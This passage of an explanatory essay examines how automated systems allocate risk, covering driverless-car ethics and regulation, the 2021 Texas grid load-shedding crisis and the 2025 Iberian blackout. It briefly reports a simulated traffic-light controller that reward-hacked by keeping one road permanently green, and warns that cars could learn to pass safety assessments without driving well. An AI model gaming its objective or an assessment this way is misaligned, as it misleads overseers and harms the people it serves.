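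Almost half a million players also completed a survey about themselves. Splitting them by age, sex, income, education, politics or religion never reversed a preference. But Awad and colleagues acknowledge that the players chose to take part, so they don't represent their countries.

### Should a car follow the vote?

Critics object that such forced choices hardly ever happen. Awad and colleagues accept that nobody knows how often they do, but argue that society must agree on an answer in advance however rare they are. That is reasonable, since there is no time to consult the public during a crash, but it doesn't make these choices a priority. Neither the Tempe crash nor the San Francisco crash involved a choice between victims, as the Tempe car needed to brake sooner and the San Francisco car needed to stay still.

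Players also had information that no car has, because the game identified every character correctly and every death was certain. In Tempe, Uber's software kept reclassifying Elaine Herzberg until just before the car hit her, so it could hardly have estimated her age.

Uncertainty can change the right answer. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the person ahead is a child and a 30% chance that it is an adult. Staying on course has a 30% chance of killing that person, while swerving has a 50% chance of killing an adult nearby. If a child's death counts k times as much as an adult's, the expected harms are:

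staying = 0.3 × (0.7k + 0.3)

swerving = 0.5

Swerving does less harm only if k is above about 1.95. Sparing the child in the game shows only that k is above 1, so an engineer can't tell from that choice what this car should do.

The law should also reject some popular preferences. A car that favoured people of high status would protect poorer people less on public roads. Awad and colleagues don't think policymakers must follow the public, but they warn of a strong backlash when a car sacrifices a child. Expected anger is a poor reason to think a rule is right. A better argument for favouring children is that they have more life to lose, but the same argument would count against anyone whose illness or disability shortens their life.

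Germany's ethics commission had already rejected such weighting in 2017. A former constitutional judge chaired it, and its members included a bishop, philosophers and car-industry executives. BMVI's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), the commission's report for the transport ministry, sets out 20 rules. Rule 9 strictly prohibits any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution in an unavoidable accident. The commission did agree with the game's players that people come before animals.

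Rule 9 forbids offsetting victims against one another, yet allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". These positions are consistent if engineers set the policy before anyone knows who will be hurt. Better braking, for instance, lowers everyone's risk, including that of people it later fails to save. On its own, this reasoning might also permit a car to swerve onto the pavement and kill one bystander to save two people in the road, because that policy could lower the average person's risk too. The rule's last sentence rules this out by forbidding those who create the risk from sacrificing people who aren't involved.

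Rule 8 adds that nobody can program a choice between one life and another in an ethically unquestionable way. A court can consider the circumstances after a human driver has made such a choice, but a programmer has to choose beforehand. The car still has to do something, and even braking in a straight line affects who gets hit. The commission's main answer is to prevent these situations through defensive driving that poses as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users.

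*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) made similar principles a condition for approving driverless vehicles. As adopted, it bans weighting by personal characteristics when a risk to life is unavoidable, and forbids giving people outside the car less protection than those inside. It also calls for manufacturers to take road users' vulnerability into account, which is difficult to combine with the ban because children are vulnerable partly because of their age. A car can slow down near a school without deciding whom to hit, but if its software uses the same estimate of harm to set its speed and to decide whom to hit, a child's age will affect both decisions.

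### Dividing risk on an ordinary street

Cars seldom have to choose who dies, but they constantly divide small risks among people. Suppose a car is overtaking a cyclist while another car approaches. These invented figures give the expected number of serious injuries per million such manoeuvres:

| Manoeuvre | Passenger | Cyclist | Oncoming driver | Total | Highest individual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
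| Pass close to the cyclist | 1 | 8 | 1 | 10 | 8 |
| Pass wide, over the centre line | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 | 5 |

A car that minimises total risk passes cyclists closely, while one that protects the worst-off person, by minimising the highest individual risk, gives them more room. Per million manoeuvres, passing closely injures two fewer people overall but five more cyclists, who don't benefit from the robotaxi's trip.

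Protecting the worst-off person can also go too far. If a third manoeuvre gave all three people a risk of 4.9, this rule would prefer it to passing wide, although it would raise the total to 14.7. An engineer can compromise by giving each manoeuvre a score and choosing the lowest:

score = total risk + λ × highest individual risk

In this example, the car passes wide if λ is above two-thirds and close if it is below. The engineer who sets λ therefore decides how many extra injuries to accept in order to share the risk more evenly. Waiting behind the cyclist would probably be safer for everyone, so the car would not overtake under either rule unless the rule also gave some weight to delay.

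Korecki, Dailisan and Carissimo (2023), in *Dynamic Value Alignment Through Preference Aggregation of Multiple Objectives*, tested a way of sharing delay, though not injury risk, at a simulated crossroads. They first trained a traffic-light controller to minimise the total number of stops. It learned to keep one road permanently on green, so cars on the other road stopped once and never got through. This was reward hacking, and it also shows that a total can look good even when the result is terrible for some people.

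Their remedy is to train a separate network for each aim, such as fewer stops or shorter waits, and let approaching drivers vote on the aims every five seconds. Each network scores the possible signals, and the controller weights those scores by the votes:

score = (share voting for fewer stops × stops score) + (share voting for shorter waits × waiting score)

Suppose the stops network gives 0.8 to leaving the light alone and 0.2 to changing it, while the waiting network gives 0.3 and 0.7. The light then changes if more than 60% of the voters want shorter waits. In the simulation, the method did better overall on speed, stops and waiting time.

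Voting is suitable for deciding who is delayed, because drivers can take turns and those who lose one vote may win the next. It is much less suitable for deciding who is put at risk of injury. A cyclist can't vote in the second before a car overtakes, and a majority of motorists could vote to pass cyclists closely every time.

### The "careful and competent" driver

Lawmakers have generally used a good human driver as the standard instead of prescribing a formula. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a self-driving car to be able to travel "safely and legally", and requires the government to write a Statement of Safety Principles for judging whether it can. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) explains that these principles must aim to make self-driving cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads safer overall.

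The department considers this a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. In public workshops, participants found the phrase somewhat ambiguous but could easily describe how such a person drives. The ten draft principles therefore describe behaviour, such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and being predictable. British officials have also adapted the framework that driving examiners use. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar test of whether an automated lane-keeping system drives as well as someone qualified to train as an examiner.

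The draft contains no numerical target, partly because early fleets will be too small to test whether they meet one. If careful drivers had one serious crash every 10 million miles, for example, a fleet would need to drive about 30 million miles without a serious crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower. Judging behaviour is more practical, but behaviour is a proxy for safety, and cars could learn to pass the assessment without driving well elsewhere.

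Comparing cars with good drivers captures a great deal of judgement that nobody has managed to write into a reward function. The comparison helps less when duties conflict. The draft doesn't rank its principles, and Waymo's school-bus failures came from prioritising the wrong one of two sensible duties.

Under the sixth principle, cars should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Suppose human drivers overtaking the same cyclist imposed risks of 4 on the passenger, 5 on the cyclist and 6 on the oncoming driver. A driverless car that passed close would cut the total from 15 to 10 but raise the cyclist's risk from 5 to 8, which the principle would probably rule out. If it passed wide, nobody would face more risk than with a human driver. Such trade-offs may be less common in practice, since Waymo claims large reductions in injury crashes involving pedestrians,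 cyclists and motorcyclists.

The consultation on the draft closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. ITS UK, a transport-industry body, supported the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). The government expects the full regulatory framework by late 2027, according to a summary of official correspondence by Beyond the Vote (2026).

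A United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for driverless systems on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported. The rules also use the competent and careful driver as their standard. Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, show that their cars pose no unreasonable risk and monitor them after deployment. UN News, in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), expected the rules to take effect within about a month, while the British government expected early 2027.

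The law firm Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* adds that cars cannot rely on software that modifies itself by learning in real time. That should make approval more meaningful, because the software can't change itself after regulators have assessed it.

The United States supported the UN rules, but its own federal standards still mostly concern equipment. NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026) proposes that cars without manual controls need not display which gear they are in. The regulator has also proposed changes to its brake standard and withdrawn a planned voluntary programme for evaluating driverless cars, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA proposes updates to federal brake standards for autonomous vehicles*. Just Auto reported that NHTSA is still developing rules for how these cars should perform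 on the road. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) describes several bills in Congress that could create a federal framework. For now, federal regulators respond to bad driving decisions mainly through investigations and recalls.

### When is misalignment acceptable?

Whichever standard a country adopts, some people will disagree with how its cars drive. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, October 2026) argues that full alignment is impossible in both theory and practice. Whoever chooses a system's values will leave out somebody's views. A short list of values is open to interpretation, and the values on a long list may conflict. Values also change, and engineers may be unable to encode every exception.

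These are good reasons to doubt that any car could match everyone's values, and the Moral Machine's results support them, but they don't show that any particular failure was unavoidable.

Van Lier and colleagues propose that developers should instead make the remaining misalignment acceptable, which requires three conditions. The risks must be limited, judged by how likely, severe and reversible the harm is. Somebody must be able to justify them publicly, including who bears them and who had the power to accept them. And the assessment must stay open to revision. They compare this to building a playground, where children will sometimes fall but designers can keep the heights low and the ground soft. As summers have become hotter, children have burned themselves on the equipment, so a playground that was once safe enough may need to be reassessed.

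A company might use this idea to excuse harm it could have prevented. Van Lier and colleagues write that misalignment isn't acceptable just because some of it is inevitable, and that developers must first reduce the risks as far as reasonably possible.

By these conditions, Waymo's school-bus failures were unacceptable, even without a known collision. A rule keeping stopped cars still while the bus's stop arm was out would have prevented the earliest failures, so the company had not reduced the risk as far as it reasonably could. The risk fell on children who had no say in it. Waymo revised its software, but the illegal passes continued.

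Suppose a fleet causes 10 deaths where human drivers would have caused 100, and a cheap update would prevent four of the 10. The 90 lives saved are a strong argument for keeping the fleet running, but they don't excuse a failure to install the update. The German rules sensibly allow regulators to license cars that reduce harm overall, but also oblige manufacturers to keep improving cars already on the road where possible and reasonable.

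Much then depends on who decides what is reasonable. Van Lier and colleagues, writing about robots that keep learning after deployment, leave open who would oversee their framework. If the company decides, the worry is justified, because the company pays for any improvement while other people bear much of the risk. California's freeway ban gives that decision to a regulator.

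## Texas, February 2021: how a grid decides who loses power

When a grid runs badly short of power, somebody has to choose which customers go without, and in very cold weather some of them may die. The operator of the Texas grid had to order such cuts for almost three days in February 2021. Officials and engineers had already determined much of the outcome, often without realising it, when they wrote the pricing software, the market rules and the emergency plans.

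### What an unserved megawatt-hour costs

Most grids can store only a little electricity, so supply has to match demand at every moment. Operators check the match by watching the grid's frequency. American generators turn in step and produce current that alternates 60 times a second (60 hertz, or Hz). If customers draw more power than the plants supply, the difference comes from the energy of the spinning generators, so they slow down and the frequency falls. If it falls too far, plants disconnect to protect their equipment, which makes the shortage worse.

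Controls at the plants correct small imbalances within seconds. Over longer periods, software works out how much each plant should produce. It looks for the cheapest combination that meets demand without overloading any plant or power line, and it keeps some capacity in reserve in case a large plant fails. In simplified form, it minimises

cost = c₁g₁ + c₂g₂ + … + cₙgₙ + V × u

where each g is a plant's output, each c is its cost per unit, and u is the demand that no plant meets. Without the last term, the cheapest plan would be to generate nothing. V is the penalty for each unserved unit. Engineers often base it on the value of lost load, an estimate of what a unit of electricity is worth to customers who want it and don't get it.

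Changing V can change the decision. For example, a town might need 100 megawatts (MW) for one hour when its wind and gas plants can supply only 90. An old oil plant could supply the other 10 MW, but starting it costs $50,000 and its fuel costs $300 per megawatt-hour (MWh), so covering the gap would cost $53,000.

| Value of lost load | Cost of running the oil plant | Cost of leaving 10 MWh unserved | Cheaper choice |
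|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 per MWh | $53,000 | $50,000 | Cut off 10 MW |
| $9,000 per MWh | $53,000 | $90,000 | Start the plant |

The decision changes at $5,300. If the shortage lasted two hours, starting the plant would be cheaper at either value, because the start-up cost would be spread over twice as much electricity.

Real operators use every plant they can before they cut off anyone's power. In Texas, the value of lost load has affected those decisions mainly through market prices. The oil plant's owner decides whether to start it, and would lose money running it for one hour if the price were capped at $5,000.

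The formula adds up all unserved electricity, so 10 MWh costs the same whether a hospital, a street of cold homes or a factory goes without. Giving each kind of customer its own value would rank them, but not necessarily in the right order. If the values reflect what customers would pay, a factory that loses $20,000 of output per MWh ranks above a family that can afford only $2,000 per MWh to keep the heating on. A rule that hospitals keep their power regardless of cost avoids this problem, but it protects only the places somebody has listed.

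### Nine minutes from collapse

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid for most of the state. It can import only about 1,220 MW from its neighbours, compared with a winter peak demand of nearly 70,000 MW. The official account of the crisis is *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas and the South Central* (2021), by the federal energy regulator (FERC) and the body that sets grid reliability standards (NERC). Across Texas and the neighbouring states, freezing equipment caused 44% of the failures at power plants, and fuel problems, mostly natural gas shortages, caused 31%.

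Power plants began failing quickly late on 14 February. Shortly after midnight, ERCOT paid some customers to use less electricity, but that was not enough. It then began load shedding, deliberately cutting off some customers to keep the rest of the grid running.

| Time on 15 February | Frequency | Total cuts ordered |
|---|---|---|
| 1:20 am | 59.944 Hz | 1,000 MW |
| 1:45 am | 59.820 Hz | 2,000 MW |
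| 1:50 am | 59.496 Hz | 5,000 MW |
| 1:55 am | 59.306 Hz | 8,500 MW |
| 2:00 am | Rising | 10,500 MW |

At 1:51 the frequency fell below 59.4 Hz, which started nine-minute timers at many power plants. If the timers had run out, about 17,000 MW of generation would have disconnected, possibly blacking out the whole ERCOT grid. The frequency recovered after 4 minutes and 23 seconds. Its lowest point was 59.304 Hz, barely above the level at which automatic devices would have started disconnecting large blocks of customers.

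In hindsight the first orders were too small, since plants were failing faster than the operators were cutting demand. But human supervision still worked under severe pressure. The operators could watch the grid's frequency, which reliably shows whether a grid is about to collapse, and they had a quick way to change it. Frequency does not show who has lost power, however.

### Why the outages didn't rotate

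ERCOT tells local utilities how many megawatts to cut, and the utilities choose which neighbourhoods lose power. They do this by switching off circuits called feeders, each of which may serve many homes and businesses. They usually plan to rotate the cuts so that nobody is without power for long.

By the evening of 15 February the cuts had reached 20,000 MW, and utilities were failing to rotate them. FERC and NERC explain that ERCOT's rules required utilities to reserve circuits carrying at least 25% of demand for automatic cuts in case the frequency collapsed. Utilities also had to spare circuits that served hospitals, police stations and other critical customers, so the remaining circuits had to bear all the cuts.

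ERCOT was shedding between 14% and 28% of demand on 15 and 16 February. If critical circuits made up 30% of demand, a figure chosen for illustration, only 45% would have been left to rotate. At the worst point, each of those customers would have had power for less than half the day even if the utilities shared the cuts perfectly:

share of time without power = 28 ÷ 45 ≈ 62%

That is about 15 hours a day without power, while customers on protected circuits lose none. Utilities eventually had to cut some of the circuits they had reserved for automatic shutoff, which weakened the grid's last defence.

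Some people went without power for as long as four days. About 70% of Texans lost it at some point, for an average of 42 hours over the week, according to the National Center for Disaster Preparedness' *Disaster Response and Equity*. The dispatch formula has no term for how outages are distributed among homes. Its penalty, V × u, is the same whether 70 similar homes each lose power for one hour or one home loses it for 70 hours, though only the 70-hour outage is likely to kill someone.

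The state's final count was 246 deaths from the storm. Insurance Journal (2022) reported that 161 people died from exposure to cold, and that most of those who died of hypothermia were 60 or older. Another 25 died when existing illnesses got worse, in some cases because they couldn't get dialysis or oxygen, and 19 died of carbon monoxide poisoning. The total also includes 22 deaths on dangerous roads, so not every death was due to the power cuts. But official counts probably miss many deaths. Colorado State University cites a BuzzFeed News estimate of more than 750, based on how far deaths in Texas exceeded the seasonal norm.

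### Cutting power to the gas supply

Some electricity customers produce the fuel that power plants burn, so cutting their power can reduce the grid's supply as well as its demand. Most of the gas production and processing sites that FERC and NERC surveyed were not on any list of critical customers, and utilities cut off some of them. Gas supplies then fell further, and so did the output of gas-fired plants.

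Cutting a feeder can therefore deepen a shortage. If a utility cuts a feeder that draws 100 MW, and that feeder powers equipment supplying gas to a 200 MW plant, the grid ends up 100 MW worse off once the plant runs out of fuel. The operator may then order more cuts, which may cut power to more gas sites.

Nobody knows how much this loop contributed, because storms also brought down power lines to gas sites and nobody had a full list of the sites. It can't have been the main cause, since gas production had been falling for about a week before the first cuts. But it was avoidable. Two utilities on a neighbouring grid contacted gas companies during the emergency and either kept the power on at their sites or confirmed that the sites had generators.

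In the terms used for driverless cars, this was largely a competence failure. Utilities already had a sound rule to spare critical customers, but their list of those customers was wrong, and correcting it would have fixed the problem. Utilities also failed to count how long each home had been cold. A better list would not have fixed that, because the order to cut megawatts did not require them to minimise that time.

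### The $9,000 price

In ERCOT's market, prices are supposed to rise as electricity becomes scarce, so that plant owners produce more and large users consume less. The pricing formula estimated scarcity from the grid's reserves, the spare capacity still available. This proxy became misleading once ERCOT began cutting off customers, because the cuts raised reserves and made electricity appear less scarce. In the first hour of cuts, one measure of reserves rose from 1,044 MW to 2,952 MW in 15 minutes because so many people had lost power.

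On 15 February the price fell at times to about $1,200 per MWh. The regulator, the Public Utility Commission of Texas, ordered ERCOT to set it at the legal maximum of $9,000, which was also the commission's estimate of the value of lost load. The order stated, "If customer load is being shed, scarcity is at its maximum" (S&P Global, 2021). ERCOT changed its pricing system that night (ERCOT, 2021). The commission's *Order Directing ERCOT* (2021) confirmed the policy but withdrew an instruction to correct earlier prices.

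The commission was right that the formula had failed, but it is less clear whether the higher price increased the electricity supply much. A staff summary of the later Texas Supreme Court case, *Pub. Util. Comm’n of Tex v. Luminant Energy Co*, attributes part of the supply failure to the pricing error. But a frozen plant can't start at any price, and the power cuts continued for two days while the price was $9,000. The higher price may have done more to keep large industrial users from switching back on.

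ERCOT cancelled its last orders for power cuts just before midnight on 17 February, but it kept the price at $9,000 per megawatt-hour until the morning of 19 February, another 32 hours according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2021). Potomac Economics (2021), the market's independent monitor, estimated that this decision overpriced electricity by $16 billion.

Consumers did not lose $16 billion, because many companies both buy and sell power. A utility that bought 100 MWh and sold 90 MWh from its own plants would overpay for only the 10 MWh difference. After subtracting sales from purchases in this way, Potomac Economics found that correcting the error would have moved about $4.2 billion between companies, not counting private contracts. Also capping the price of reserves at $9,000 would have brought the total to $5.1 billion.

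The monitor's case was that the order had tied the price to the cuts, and the cuts had ended. Some companies that had sensibly bought enough electricity in advance still faced charges they couldn't have insured against, which might ruin them. ERCOT was still in an emergency and had reason to fear a relapse, but that fear alone can't justify the full price. The value of one more unit of reserves is roughly

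P(more cuts) × value of lost load

With a 10% chance of more cuts, that is $900. A price of $9,000 makes sense only if cuts are certain.

The argument against correcting the prices retroactively was about who would pay. The commission's chairman, Arthur D'Andrea, warned, "You don't know who you're hurting" (The Texas Tribune, 2021). Companies had already settled other contracts at the inflated prices, and generators had kept running because they expected to be paid those prices. Potomac Economics accepted that these contracts made a full correction harder. It proposed, at a minimum, correcting the charges that companies couldn't have insured against, and it didn't oppose covering the costs of generators that would otherwise have run at a loss.

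That compromise seems better than leaving everything alone, because it would have helped the companies with the strongest complaint while disturbing fewer contracts. The commission refused to correct the energy prices, and the delay made them harder to correct because more contracts settled every day. Financial losses are easier to undo than deaths, but an automated market can spread a wrong price through so many deals that nobody can cleanly reverse it.

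A Texas appeals court ruled in March 2023 that the pricing orders were invalid (Curriden, 2023, *Texas Court Rules PUC Price-Setting During Winter Storm Uri Unlawful*). The state's Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in June 2024. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the Supreme Court reasoned that the legal goal of competitive prices sometimes has to yield to keeping the grid running, and that the commission had the power to reprice but no duty to do so.

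### Which neighbourhoods lost power

No public record shows every circuit that utilities cut, so researchers have had to infer who lost power. *The inequitable distribution of power interruptions during the 2021 Texas winter storm* (Shah, 2023) compared satellite images of Texas at night during the storm with images from the previous year. It counted areas that became much darker than usual as blacked out, then matched them with census data for neighbourhoods of typically fewer than 2,000 people.

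About 33% of people in the neighbourhoods with the largest minority populations lost power, compared with 18% or 19% in predominantly white ones. UMass Amherst had publicised an early analysis by the same team that put the ratio at four to one, but the published paper gives a range of 1.5 to 3. Comparing places within the same county changed the estimates substantially, so part of the gap reflects which counties had the worst outages.

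Having a hospital, police station or water plant nearby doesn't explain the gap either, because neighbourhoods with at least one had only 16% lower odds of losing power.

Grineski, Collins and colleagues (2023) surveyed 753 households by telephone for *Social Disparities in the Duration of Power and Piped Water Outages*. After adjusting for other differences, they estimated that Black households lost power for 58.6 hours and white households for 34.8. Hispanic households did not differ significantly from white ones. The exact figures are uncertain because the survey included only 81 Black households and took place five months after the outages. Grineski and colleagues also cite an online survey that found little difference in outage length between racial groups.

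The results for income conflict more sharply. In Shah's raw figures, income made almost no difference, but after adjustment, richer neighbourhoods were more likely to lose power, especially those with large minority populations. Grineski and colleagues found no significant effect. *Community-scale big data reveals disparate impacts of the Texas winter storm*, a study of Harris County, which includes most of Houston, found that poorer areas were hit harder. It used unusually low human activity to identify the worst-hit areas, where the median household income was $40,853, compared with $56,429 for the county.

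These studies measured different things. A satellite that passes once a night can miss a short outage, and clouds hid much of Texas on some nights. Low activity may mean that people had lost power, but it may also mean that they had nowhere to go or no way to get there. None of the methods can reliably distinguish deliberate cuts from storm damage.

The evidence for a racial gap in outages is fairly strong, since a satellite study and a household survey both found one. The evidence on income is too mixed to support a conclusion. Neither study shows that anyone chose neighbourhoods by race. The gap could come from old equipment, the location of critical sites, or the utilities' choice of feeders. Circuit-by-circuit records from the utilities would help settle the cause, and a regulator could require utilities to publish those records after every large emergency.

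### What Texas changed

After the crisis, the state lowered the maximum price of electricity from $9,000 to $5,000 per MWh, according to The Dallas Express. The lower cap limits the damage from another pricing mistake, but it reduces the reward for keeping a rarely used plant ready for winter.

The cap is no longer a good guide to what customers lose. A 2024 study by the consultancy Brattle for ERCOT put the average value of lost load at about $35,000 per MWh, seven times the cap. If the 2021 cuts averaged 14,000 MW over 70 hours, the loss would be about $9 billion at the old value and $34 billion at the new one. Even the higher figure may be too low for a long freeze, because the third day without heating does far more harm than the first hour. FERC and NERC cite economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, who put the state's total losses from the outages at $80 billion to $130 billion.

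Senate Bill 3, which became law in June 2021, requires officials to map the electricity supply chain and write rules for registering gas facilities as critical. Only facilities prepared for extreme weather can qualify. This condition is sensible, since protecting a site that will freeze anyway wastes power that could heat homes. But every addition to the register leaves fewer circuits to share the cuts. In the earlier example, protecting another 5% of demand would raise the remaining customers' time without power from 62% to 70%.

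Households can also register a resident who depends on medical equipment, but this doesn't guarantee them electricity, because a utility that cuts a whole feeder can't spare one house on it. Switches that control fewer homes, or batteries in the homes of people who need them, would protect these households without exempting all their neighbours.

Data centres have since become a large new source of demand. Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, covers data centres and other users of at least 75 MW. Those that connect after the end of 2025 must generally have equipment that lets utilities cut their power during load shedding, though critical industrial and gas sites are exempt. The law also provides for a voluntary scheme that pays large users to reduce demand before load shedding becomes necessary.

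Cutting large users first could spare many homes. If 5,000 MW of a 20,000 MW cut came from data centres, the customers in the rotation example would be without power 47% of the time instead of 62%. This overstates the benefit if the data centres helped cause the shortage, because cutting them would only remove demand they had added.

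## The Iberian blackout of April 2025

On 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed 27 seconds after the first large group of generators disconnected. Automatic devices made almost every decision in that time, whereas the Texas operators had a few minutes to order the power cuts that saved their grid. More than 50 million people lost power, for up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 hours in parts of Spain, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

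ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, convened a panel of 49 experts, which published its final report in March 2026. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes the event as the first European blackout caused by excessive voltage.

### Voltage and reactive power

Voltage is the electrical pressure that drives current through a wire. Spain's main transmission lines run at about 400 kilovolts (kV). Voltage well above that can destroy equipment, so power plants have devices that measure it and disconnect the plant when the voltage passes a set limit. Engineers call this a trip.

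Voltage depends heavily on reactive power, which comes from energy that the electric and magnetic fields around lines and machines store and return in every cycle of the alternating current. This energy does no useful work, but a surplus of reactive power raises voltage and a shortage lowers it. Long lines that carry little electricity produce a surplus. Generators can absorb it, and so can shunt reactors, which are large coils that operators switch on when voltage is too high.

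Spanish rules required large conventional plants, such as nuclear and gas plants, to absorb more reactive power as voltage rose. Most wind and solar plants followed a simpler rule:

reactive power absorbed = k × power generated

Here k is a fixed ratio. The rule works well enough while output is steady, but when output falls, the plant absorbs less reactive power, even if the voltage is already too high. One group of plants near Granada was generating 355 MW and absorbing 165 megavars of reactive power, so its k was about 0.46. At that ratio, cutting output by 100 MW leaves another 46 megavars on the grid.

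### From oscillation to collapse

The trouble began with oscillations, in which power and voltage swing back and forth across a grid. If the oscillations grow, they can split the grid apart. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), the Spanish grid operator's own account, traces the first large oscillation to a solar plant in Badajoz that probably had a faulty control system.

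| Time on 28 April | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:08 | A first oscillation moves voltages by up to about 30 kV |
| From 12:07 | Operators reconnect spare lines and cut exports |
| 12:19 to 12:22 | A second oscillation spreads across Europe |
| 12:26 | Red Eléctrica schedules an extra gas plant, which cannot start before 14:00 |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage begins to rise across Spain |
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW disconnects near Granada |
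| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | The Iberian grid falls out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The grid collapses |

The operators' countermeasures damped both oscillations, but they also left more lines connected with less power flowing through them, which raised the voltage. Voltage had sometimes dropped too low during the oscillations, so operators had switched off eight shunt reactors. They switched on five as the voltage recovered.

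At 12:32, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW, partly to follow their schedules, and absorbed less reactive power as a result. Some rooftop solar panels, which Red Eléctrica can't monitor, also shut down. The Spanish government's inquiry, Committee 28-A's *Non-confidential version of the report of the committee for the analysis* (2025), cites a substation where voltage rose from 413 to 428 kV in 57 seconds. Only about 58% of the country's shunt reactor capacity was switched on. Operators had to connect the rest by hand and ran out of time.

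As generators disconnected, the frequency fell, and automatic load shedding began cutting off customers. In Texas that was the right response, because the grid had too little power. In Spain high voltage had caused the shortage, and cutting off customers left the lines even more lightly loaded. Red Eléctrica and the committee both think this pushed the voltage higher still. The load-shedding devices worked as designed, but they responded only to frequency.

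One cable to France also kept exporting 1,000 MW until just before the blackout. Operators had fixed its flow to help damp the oscillations, and the setting had no provision for a collapse in Spain. The committee doubts that importing power through the cable would have saved the grid, since it would not have brought the voltage down.

### A chain of three generators

A plant that trips because of high voltage protects itself but raises the voltage for its neighbours. It stops absorbing reactive power, and the lines that carried its electricity produce more reactive power because they are more lightly loaded. After the Granada trip, voltage at the nearby transmission substation rose from about 418 to 424 kV.

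Suppose three plants share a stretch of the grid, and each raises the voltage by 6 kV when it disconnects. Plant A disconnects at 430 kV, B at 435 and C at 440. The voltage drifts up to 430 kV.

| Voltage | Plant that disconnects | Voltage afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 430 kV | A | 436 kV |
| 436 kV | B | 442 kV |
| 442 kV | C | 448 kV |

Every device has protected its own plant, and the area has no generation left. If A's limit had been higher, no plant would have disconnected at 430 kV. But raising it to 440 kV would only make the cascade harder to start, not prevent it. If the voltage later drifted to 435 kV, B would trip and raise it to 441 kV, and A and C would disconnect together.

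Voltage control can stop the cascade after it starts. If B and C respond to A's trip by absorbing enough extra reactive power to lower the voltage by 4 kV, the voltage settles at 432 kV, below both of their limits. The ENTSO-E panel's simulations support this, indicating that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the real cascade.

Spain also had an unusually small safety margin for high voltage. Its rules let the 400 kV network reach 435 kV, whereas Portugal's limit was 420 kV. Yet Spanish generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service. The operator could therefore legally run the grid at a voltage where some plants were allowed to disconnect.

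### Early trips and weak voltage control

Some plants disconnected before they should have. The panel found protection settings below the required limits, and some devices that tripped instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. But T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* notes that the panel could not establish the cause of most of the early trips.

The Granada trip shows why it is hard to say who broke the rules. It happened at a transformer between the 400 kV grid and the plants' own 220 kV network. The owner told the government committee that the protection was set correctly and had worked properly, because voltage on the 220 kV side had exceeded 242.5 kV. At the transformer's nominal ratio, that would mean about 440 kV on the main grid, but Red Eléctrica measured 424 kV or less. The transformer may still have been adjusted for the low voltages of a few minutes earlier, which would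 explain the difference. Even if the owner's reading was right, the protection apparently tripped at once, although the rules required the plants behind it to withstand such a voltage for a time.

So the device may have correctly followed a setting that broke the rules. Other trips were legitimate. One plant disconnected at 443.8 kV, above the level it had to withstand. The committee considers that further disconnections were to be expected from about then on.

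Voltage control was also weaker than the rules required. Several conventional plants absorbed too little reactive power that morning, and some even produced it, which made the problem worse. The rules required them to match a target at least 75% of the time, so a plant could miss the target when the grid most needed voltage control and still comply. Some plants didn't manage even 75%, and they paid no penalty.

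Most wind and solar plants, by contrast, were not required to respond to voltage. They had to keep their reactive power at a fixed ratio to their output. Red Eléctrica found that they broke this rule in about 22% of cases, but even if they had followed it, they would have absorbed less reactive power as their output fell.

### Who was responsible?

Red Eléctrica mainly blames the generators. It argues that voltages were within legal limits at noon, that conventional plants then failed to control them, and that several plants tripped improperly. Grids have to survive the loss of any one component, a standard known as N-1, and Red Eléctrica counts twelve failures that day. Several of the twelve were trips in the same cascade, so the count makes the blackout look like more of a coincidence than it was. The same method would count three failures in the three-generator example, although only A's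 limit was too low.

The generators say they behaved normally or did what the rules allowed. None of the companies told the government committee that its conventional plants had behaved differently from previous days, but this is a weak defence if those plants had often provided too little voltage control before. Renewable companies have a better defence, since trade associations said in a statement published by Strategic Energy Europe that renewables "were not legally allowed" to take part in voltage control at the time. EPRI (2025), an electricity research institute, adds that Spain had for many years required renewable plants to be capable of voltage control but had not used that capability.

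Carbon Brief's *What we do and do not know about the blackout* summarises the findings of the government's inquiry as errors at conventional plants and "bad planning" by the grid operator, Red Eléctrica. The evening before the blackout, a gas plant that Red Eléctrica had scheduled to control voltage in the south-west broke down. Red Eléctrica scheduled a replacement, but only until 9 am the next day. That left 11 large thermal plants running at 12:30, the fewest on any day that year. Red Eléctrica replied that voltages had been normal and that similar numbers of plants had caused no problems on other days.

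The government was hardly neutral, since the minister responsible for energy chaired the inquiry. Red Eléctrica had proposed rules requiring renewables to control voltage, which were still awaiting approval in April. The ENTSO-E panel was more independent, with leaders from Austria and Hungary, although *28 April 2025 Blackout* (ENTSO-E, 2026) lists members from Red Eléctrica and the Spanish regulator. The panel declined to assign liability.

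The evidence supports shared responsibility. Red Eléctrica is right that plants broke rules, but it knew that most renewables could not help control voltage, and it chose how many conventional plants to keep running. The authorities had also left useful equipment idle.

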